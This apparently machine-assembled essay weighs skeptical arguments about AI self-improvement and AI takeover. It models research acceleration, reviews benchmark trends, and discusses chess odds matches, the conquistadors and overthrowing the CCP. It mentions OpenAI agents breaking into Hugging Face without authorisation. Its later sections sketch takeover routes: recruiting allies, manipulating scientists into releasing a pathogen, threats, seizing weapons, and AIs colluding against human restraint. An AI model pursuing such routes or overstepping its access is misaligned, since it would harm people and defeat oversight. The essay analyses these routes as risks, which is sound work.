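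Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Physical limits may slow progress too, since factories take time to build and transistors can't shrink forever. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

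The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionately more intelligent machine. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that the hundredth round of improvement would achieve as much as the first.

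### A simple model of self-improvement

Thorstad's evidence shows that each advance takes more research than the last. But if AI does the research, each advance also adds to the research workforce. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the amount of research each advance requires.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* be the quality of the software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do research twice as fast. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of *R* brings *r* doublings of *A*. In suitable units:

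A = R^r, so R = A^(1/r)

Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce is also twice as productive as it was, so the time for each doubling is:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as the recent rate for the efficiency of training.

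| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.8 months | 44 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 2.0 months | 16 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. At an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes 64% more research than the last, but the workforce doubles, so progress still speeds up. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore can't settle the matter unless it also shows how steep they are. Thorstad recognises that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, which he treats as one of several reasons for doubt.

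Even in the top row, where progress slows, software becomes 32 times better in under four years. Superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would bring it sooner.

### What researchers know about r

Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are very wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, which would mean a slowdown. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for software, drawn from fields such as computer vision and chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same line of work and finds the evidence for explosive growth inconclusive.

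The data behind these estimates are crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. The figures also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those could raise *r*.

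Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project what full automation would do. Their version of the model has a separate term for how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. In their projection, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

That projection assumes that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe because, as Chan and colleagues themselves point out, researchers often duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, with the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That would still be dramatic, so most of the doubt concerns *r* itself and whatever the model leaves out.

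### What the model leaves out

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI systems. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, because a larger workforce would just wait longer for chips. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like that. Small tests already predict some large-scale results, but others appear only at large scale. Some software advances also help only with enough computing power, so a sudden increase in new ideas might be of little use until somebody built more data centres.

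Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. The largest training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. In the simple model, with an *r* of 1.4, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 25 months. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that such growth is possible only if the time for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Long training runs therefore rule out the most extreme curves, but progress could still become much faster than it is now.

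Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that always picks the most promising experiment. It finishes in 9.4 units of time when a test takes one unit, and in 902 when a test takes 100. Better judgement avoids wasted tests but can't speed up the necessary ones. Slow tests are a bigger obstacle in biology than in AI research, where many tests are programs.

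The model also treats software quality as one number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates making AI cheaper to run from making it more capable. In its model, an explosion requires the gains from both to outpace diminishing returns. If AI research only made systems cheaper, a company could run many more copies of a mediocre AI researcher and still get stuck on problems that require a better one.

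One can therefore reasonably reject Bostrom's steepest curve and still take faster progress seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophical criticism and similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

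The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model.

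According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its test can no longer show clearly whether the trend is continuing.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If a system with a 16-hour time horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how Marcus can be right about reliability while the time horizon keeps growing. The shorter figure might matter more for a secret plan that one mistake could expose.

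ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which allows a fair comparison between models. Astra scored 99.9% with extra software features designed by OpenAI. A reader who cited the test against Newport wrote that models had completely solved it, but that fits only the higher score.

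Another of Newport's readers dismissed benchmarks as tests of knowledge. That doesn't describe ARC-AGI-3 well, because knowing more facts helps little there. But puzzles with clear rules and a definite solution are still much easier to train for than most of what people do at work.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Fast progress doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that one can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether such a loop has started.

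Better evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their code themselves, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that Claude did about 1% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision early in 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders should treat the exact figure with caution.

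Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35% faster. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument. It applies as long as people have to do a large share of the work, but becomes much weaker as that share approaches zero.

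Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI self-improvement is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

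Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4% a point. But they also expect the value of each point to be rising, since a better model can take over tasks that earlier ones couldn't do. An average over a year and a half may therefore understate the value of the latest point. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way but could begin in the near future.

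Results from OpenAI are similarly mixed. The share of its research computing power used by AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so the company evidently finds them useful. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), considers OpenAI's results on real research tasks flat. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's latest model fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, though these problems take people hours or days.

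If AI takes over the remaining work within a few years, it could add an enormous amount of labour. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at 500,000 tokens for one researcher's daily work, this would equal about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But the estimate assumes that the models are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

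### Which doubts have survived

Some of the skeptics' confident predictions have already failed. LeCun said in a 2022 interview that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Little more than a year later, models were answering such questions correctly. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong if the "wall" meant that performance would stop improving.

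El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. His graph of "observed" progress could not have shown acceleration, because he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a formula that assumes smooth improvement. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose sharply. But no model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

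Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. Training computing power grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency perhaps threefold, for a combined growth of about 12- to 15-fold. Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled every three or four months, which is 8- to 16-fold a year, so it has roughly kept pace with these inputs. Thorstad could reply that a task twice as long doesn't require twice the intelligence. Either way, his doubt about sustained growth still stands, because a few years of data can't show that a trend will continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

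El Louadi's more important claim is also still partly right. He wrote that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, and none has publicly done so since. People still set the research priorities. He was less convincing when he treated the lack of self-improvement as strong evidence about the future, because until recently AI could do very little AI research.

The most serious remaining doubt is whether progress in AI research would carry over to other fields. Programs can check in seconds whether new code runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. Nobody can check that quickly whether a diplomatic strategy or a business will succeed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a self-sustaining acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as coding and mathematics, more likely in the near term than one in "broad" abilities. Even the narrow acceleration could be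 brief. For example, if a program already uses chips at 50% of their potential, AI can at most double its efficiency.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory might become very good at raising benchmark scores without producing a system that is much better at running a company or a war. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could still improve AI in other areas, for instance if an AI researcher discovered how to make models learn from very few examples. Narrow AI might then find the innovations that Newport thinks are missing.

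### When forecasters expect it

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

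The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, focuses on an earlier milestone, when AI can take over the work of building AI. One marker of that milestone is a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and a system with that horizon could still fail half the time.

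Other forecasts concern the speed of research. In August 2025, METR published a small study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His company would profit if investors believed him, though he has access to evidence that outsiders lack.

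These forecasts disagree less than they appear to. AI could replace programmers by 2030 and still be worse than a good teacher or judge in 2045, particularly if narrow abilities improve first. The institute's definition is probably too strict a test of whether AI could take over, because a system could be a mediocre teacher and still excel at hacking, strategy and weapons research. Replacing programmers is probably too weak a test, unless the AIs that replace them soon learn the other skills.

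## Doubts that greater intelligence would bring enough power

If someone did build a superintelligence, it would still have to turn its ability into control over people who resist, and many skeptics doubt that it could. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that people often assume without argument that its power would be practically unlimited. Even a machine with all the memory and computing power it could use would have to obey the laws of physics. It would also need things that people own or know. Skeptics and their critics disagree about how much it could do without those things and how hard they would be to get.

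### Power that people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but doubt that this will necessarily give it much power.

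Narayanan and Kapoor argue from human history. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use AI. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory similarly objects to picturing a battle between AIs and unaided humans. It argues that people play chess matches without a computer but would use every tool they had in a real conflict.

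People can prevent a loss of control by keeping capable systems from gaining power or by making sure that powerful systems have acceptable goals. Many takeover-risk researchers doubt that the first approach will work and concentrate on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor do the opposite. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, auditing its work, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. For example, an AI that orders a hospital's supplies could have a spending limit and no access to patient records.

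They expect companies to want such controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They also expect people to be slow to give AI important work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

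The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, draws a similar conclusion from politics. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, and training that makes AI better at coding and science might produce something more like him than like Stalin.

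Critics reply that people are already granting AI a lot of power. Anthropic estimates that Claude already does about a quarter of its research and development with little supervision. The Pentagon has asked Anthropic to let it use the company's leading model for any lawful purpose, potentially including autonomous weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. This is a serious gap in an argument about takeover, since command of weapons is the most dangerous power anyone could grant. They also admit that if a human has to approve every action, the human tends to approve them without checking or the company loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits and access limits for this reason, but those take time and money too.

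Narayanan and Kapoor's point about people with AI assistance is weaker than it looks, because they credit the human with every improvement in the machine. They acknowledge that in chess a human partner can now hardly do better than accept the computer's move, but they attribute this to the computer's speed and expect few important tasks to be like chess. Yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than biologists could by working patiently. If a machine contributes nearly all the thinking, its human partner stays in charge only as long as the machine does what that person wants. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to make less important.

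AI can also use the tools and institutions that made people powerful. It can rent computers, run programs and hire people. One of Patel's readers adds that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist means, which could give AI a lot of authority without any scheming.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that will help settle whether greater intelligence would bring enough power. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think elections involve so much chance that good human forecasters are already about as accurate as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models beat the median member of the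 public and, if the trend continues, will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would be consistent with the prediction, unless the models went on to take a clear lead. Experiments have already cast doubt on the prediction about persuasion.

The distinction between capability and power holds up well. An AI with no access to money, machines or people can't take over anything, however clever it is, so limiting access is a real defence. But people may not keep limiting it, and the limits may not work. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face even though nobody had granted them access.

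### Knowledge that thinking can't supply

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, doubts that a single AI system, even with plenty of access, will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, he accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task. Chess programs can improve entirely inside a computer, because the rules are simple and the board shows everything, but most other tasks depend on knowledge that a machine has to get from outside.

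Some of that knowledge is in books, but there is a limit to what reading more of them can add. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding of it by reading another 180. Other knowledge belongs to particular people and firms. Lee cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the facts they needed were scattered across the economy. The foreman of a chip factory may know which machine drifts out of adjustment in humid weather, and some of his knowledge will be tacit, meaning that he can use it but can't put it into words. Lee therefore expects chip companies to have the best AI for designing chips, and arms manufacturers the best AI for making weapons. These companies would have no reason to share what they know with a rogue system.

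Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody does an experiment. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that designs microscopic factories and secretly spreads them around the globe, but Lee thinks this would take years of trial and error with extremely expensive machinery. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* argues that self-improvement could also be slow, since a mind that redesigned itself might have to relearn things at the speed of its human teachers.

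Slow experiments create the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad expects in AI research. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much it matters. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and suppose that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 70 percent of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3. A ten-year weapons programme would then take a little over three years. Making the thinking infinitely fast would save only another 26 days. The political writer Richard Hanania quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making the same point, that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold.

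The result depends on *p* and on whether the other work still takes as long as before. Edison called genius 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. If that were literally true, even infinitely fast thought would speed up invention by only about 1 percent. But much of the other work can be done in parallel. If each of his 1,600 tests had taken a day, they would have taken more than four years at one workbench but only 16 days at 100. Extra workbenches don't help when each test depends on the result of the last. The table shows the ten-year programme again, with thinking 100 times faster and different speeds for the physical work.

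| Speed of physical work | Speed-up of the whole project | Time for the ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 3.3 times | 37 months |
| 3 times faster | 9.3 times | 13 months |
| 10 times faster | 27 times | 4 months |

Better thinking could also reduce the number of tests. Bostrom told Lee in an interview that a superintelligence could look for designs that tolerate uncertainty, like Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. In the comments on his essay, Lee accepts that simulation can reduce the number of physical tests but not that it can replace them all. Any simulation makes simplifying assumptions, he writes, and only physical tests show whether they are the right ones. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its description. A reader replies that engineers design skyscrapers without first building several that collapse. That example shows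 what simulation can do, but engineers have generations of experience with steel and concrete, and nobody has comparable data for microscopic factories.

Some delays exist only to protect people. A reader of Hanania's *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* writes that scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in about a weekend, and that eight months of testing then revealed almost nothing to fix. An attacker could skip safety trials, but it would still have to find out whether its weapon worked.

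An AI would also need someone to do the physical work. It could hire people, trick them or use robots. Lee considers hiring in a discussion with other readers, in response to Karnofsky's scenario of AIs that build up enough military force to overpower civilization. He says that even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, the AIs couldn't simply start building killer robots. A large factory needs permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and the workers would figure out what they were making. On a deserted island, the AIs would have to build ports and airports first, and the US government would notice the deliveries.

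Another reader suggests that an AI could take over systems that already give people instructions, such as the computers that direct what Amazon warehouse workers pack. Lee calls this a good example but has trouble seeing how it would help an AI get from swarms of consumer drones to control of the world. Capable robots would remove the need for human workers, but today's robots can do little of this work.

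Lee's argument works best against a rogue AI that starts out alone and has to build everything in secret, and is much less convincing when companies already use the AI. As firms use AI on their designs, emails and records, it gains the local knowledge that Lee expects to keep power dispersed, and a rocket company and a chip company may both rent the same model. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, but he thinks they should avoid giving it that much control.

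The bottleneck also matters less for attacks that need no new hardware. Stealing money or breaking into a network requires little physical work, and armies already have plenty of weapons that someone could seize. A takeover that depends on new technology probably couldn't happen within days of the first superintelligence, because the technology would need physical trials. But a delay of one to three years would help only if people knew they had to use that time.

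### Positions that nobody can win

The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel grants even more than Lee. His essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, assumes a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem. Hoel still isn't worried, because he thinks that in many contests intelligence can't make up for a bad position. A superintelligence would beat him at chess from the usual start, but he could easily defeat it if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks great human players with a 30-second head start would probably win consistently. The machine might think 100 times faster, but the game would run at the same speed for both sides.

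He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. Humanity starts with bases all over the map, while the AI starts with a single unit. He thinks no strategy could win consistently.

Chess players have tested a milder version of Hoel's example. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, now plays matches at "odds", starting without one of its pieces. Players usually value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so a full set is worth 39 points, excluding the king. Leela loses about 8 percent of its force when it starts without a knight, compared with 79 percent in Hoel's version.

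The scores below come from VnExpress's Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and the chess programmer Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. All the opponents are grandmasters. Rapid games are much shorter than classical ones, blitz games last a few minutes, and bullet games are even shorter.

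| Leela plays without | Opponent | Speed | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | Rapid, unofficial | Won 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
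| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drew |

The chess engine Leela was already far stronger than any human when it lost to Navara in March 2024. Before the later matches, its developers trained a version specifically for odds games. Its results improved much with the same handicap, so the size of the handicap that intelligence can overcome depends partly on practice at playing from behind. Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, was surprised to lose despite starting with an extra rook.

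The human players did much better with more time. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Liang lost six of his blitz games, drew four and won none. That leaves one win and three draws in his four slower games. Benjamin, who was 60 and well past his peak, had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, and he won the match. Leela replied instantly throughout, so it might have done better had it used its time too. In November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela in Jerusalem in even slower games, mostly with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that even in classical chess, an extra rook may no longer guarantee that a master wins.

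Benjamin won his first two games by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked together. Computers have long played such positions poorly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a similar weakness. The best programs can misjudge a "fortress", a position in which the weaker side can't make progress but can't lose either, and Leela is no better at this. So a system can be superhuman overall and still have faults that a weaker opponent can exploit. But people found these faults by studying a great many games, and they might not get to study a hostile superintelligence before facing it.

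The world resembles an odds game in chess in some ways that favour people. An AI would begin with far less than its opponents, and it couldn't practise properly. The chess engine Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by mid-2024, and it could lose any of them without consequences. An AI that attempted a takeover and failed might never get another chance. People would also only need to avoid permanent defeat, not to win.

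But the chess comparison leaves out the possibility that people will give an AI more power. One of Hoel's readers thinks a more likely danger is that humanity "simply hands over the keys" by letting AI make more and more decisions. An AI could wait for this to happen, as Karnofsky also expects it to. It also wouldn't face a single opponent, because countries and companies compete with one another and some might help it. Hoel's lone agent has to start fighting immediately with a single unit, when it is weakest.

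Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. He is right that small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, and more intelligence doesn't remove them. But people cope with weather they can't predict by building roofs and carrying umbrellas. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of an expert pinball player, who can't predict the ball's path far ahead but keeps the ball within reach of the flippers. Likewise, an AI might correct its course as events unfold, or choose a plan that works in any weather.

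Some positions are unwinnable for any intelligence, and a new AI on an isolated computer is probably in one. But the odds matches suggest that it is hard to tell in advance how large a disadvantage makes winning impossible. Grandmasters misjudged how much a rook was worth, even though they understand chess far better than anyone understands world conquest.

### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

Takeover-risk researchers often illustrate Bostrom's comparison with evolution using chimpanzees, whose minds are somewhat weaker than ours and who now survive only where we let them. David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, objects that humans had better minds than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years without becoming more powerful than them. He thinks people began to accumulate technologies that brought significant power only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution,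 in which people inherit knowledge and add to it. The industrial revolution also didn't happen because people were suddenly born smarter.

Chapman underrates early humans. They used fire, spears and warm clothing to settle most of the continents before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But a human who grew up without language or tools would have little advantage over a chimpanzee, and no individual could build a steam engine from nothing. Patel adds that Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick, though Trevithick himself gained little from it.

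The obvious reply is that AI inherits human culture. A new model learns in months from books, scientific papers and code that took people thousands of years to produce, and every copy then has that knowledge. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, by contrast, still doesn't learn algebra. Intelligence therefore matters even if human power comes mostly from culture, because absorbing a culture and adding to it takes intelligence.

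However, people already have this culture, so AI doesn't start with the kind of lead that we have over chimpanzees. To gain one, AI systems would have to develop knowledge that people couldn't follow. They might do so if they did most of the world's research and exchanged results faster than anyone could read them, but Lee's bottlenecks could limit how fast they made discoveries. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a difference in minds can eventually produce an enormous difference in power, but not how long that would take for AI.

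The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a better comparison in one respect, because the two sides were equally intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. One of Lee's readers points out that Europeans brought cannons and muskets, and that they would have needed decades to make metal tools if they had arrived without any.

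Weapons weren't enough, though. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses, and he survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Other expeditions had similar weapons and failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

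Unlike Cortés, an AI would have no home country to send reinforcements, and at least at first it would face people with the same technology. But it might find allies as Cortés did. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to use him against the Aztecs, and they ended up as subjects of the Spanish crown. A government that gave AI command of its forces to defeat a rival could make the same mistake. AI is also immune to every human disease, and one of Hanania's readers imagines it manipulating a few ambitious scientists into releasing a pathogen from a laboratory. The conquests show that a small force can overthrow an empire without being more intelligent, but only when its opponents are already divided or sick.

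### Could an AI overthrow the Chinese Communist Party?

In 2023 Hanania asked how a superintelligence would overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. The party commands an army, censors the internet and watches for rivals, and few organisations are harder to overthrow. Hanania called himself a complete novice on AI and said his confidence was low, but his question is a good test of any account of how an AI would take over the world.

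Hanania argues that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems, because some are easy enough for an ordinary person to solve and others are too hard for anyone. No argument, however brilliant, would get Xi Jinping to resign and try to play American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Bringing democracy to China may be similar. Someone with an IQ of 120 would probably have more sensible ideas about it than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything.

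An AI also couldn't rehearse a coup as it can rehearse chess. It can simulate chess exactly, but a simulation of China would be only as good as the information in it. The simulation would also have to model relationships between people, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the population. Six people form 15 pairs, while China's 1.4 billion people form about a quintillion. If the AI instead outwitted one opponent after another without a master plan, each would be tougher than the last, since a state is much harder to fool than a few engineers. Meanwhile, people would have time to respond, perhaps by building other AIs to stop it.

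Hanania published some of his readers' replies and changed his mind about part of this. One reader observes that you can drive from Los Angeles to New York without a model of every other driver, by heading north-east and avoiding whatever is in front of you. Others argue that an AI wouldn't need to understand Chinese politics if it could kill everyone, for instance with a virus that stayed dormant until it had infected the whole population. Hanania calls these the most important comments and concedes that his reasoning about complexity now seems wrong.

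Killing everyone would not be enough for an AI to take over, because it depends on people to run power stations and chip factories. It would first need robots that could replace them. It could instead threaten to release a virus, but the people it threatened would have to believe it and be unable to strike back at its data centres. Such a threat might also win concessions without giving the AI control.

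Another reader imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than we do, so that a second would feel like 11 days. It could prepare very thoroughly for a conversation, but officials would still take days to answer a letter and years to rise through the party. If planning made up a tenth of the time a coup required, then by the bottleneck formula, infinitely fast planning would shorten the coup by only a tenth.

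Hanania's doubts about political manipulation are still reasonable, particularly for an AI that starts outside China with no position there. But they don't rule out an attack that bypasses politics, and they are even weaker for an AI that the party itself has installed. If Chinese officials relied on it for intelligence reports and personnel decisions, they would already have let it past the defences Hanania has in mind.

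### Other AIs as a check

Many skeptics expect other AIs to stop any single AI from taking over. Lee expects "a pluralistic and competitive economy" in which no system is best at everything. A reader of Lee's essay adds that by the time a superintelligence appears, earlier systems will have fixed the security flaws and used up the easy ways to make money that takeover stories rely on. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI pulls far ahead of the rest of civilization. If progress is gradual, a new system will be only slightly better than the systems guarding against it, which will have far more computers.

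The check fails if the AIs cooperate. Another of Hanania's readers imagines that many AIs have grown rich and people decide to rein them in. He suggests the AIs would then share an interest in protecting what they had. Hanania doubts that they would stop at wealth, since people could still strike back at them.

But a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. Each AI would have to trust that the others would join the revolt and share the gains. People could also reward AIs that reported a plot, and test them with fake invitations to join one. Collusion is a bigger worry among copies of a single model than among systems from rival companies.

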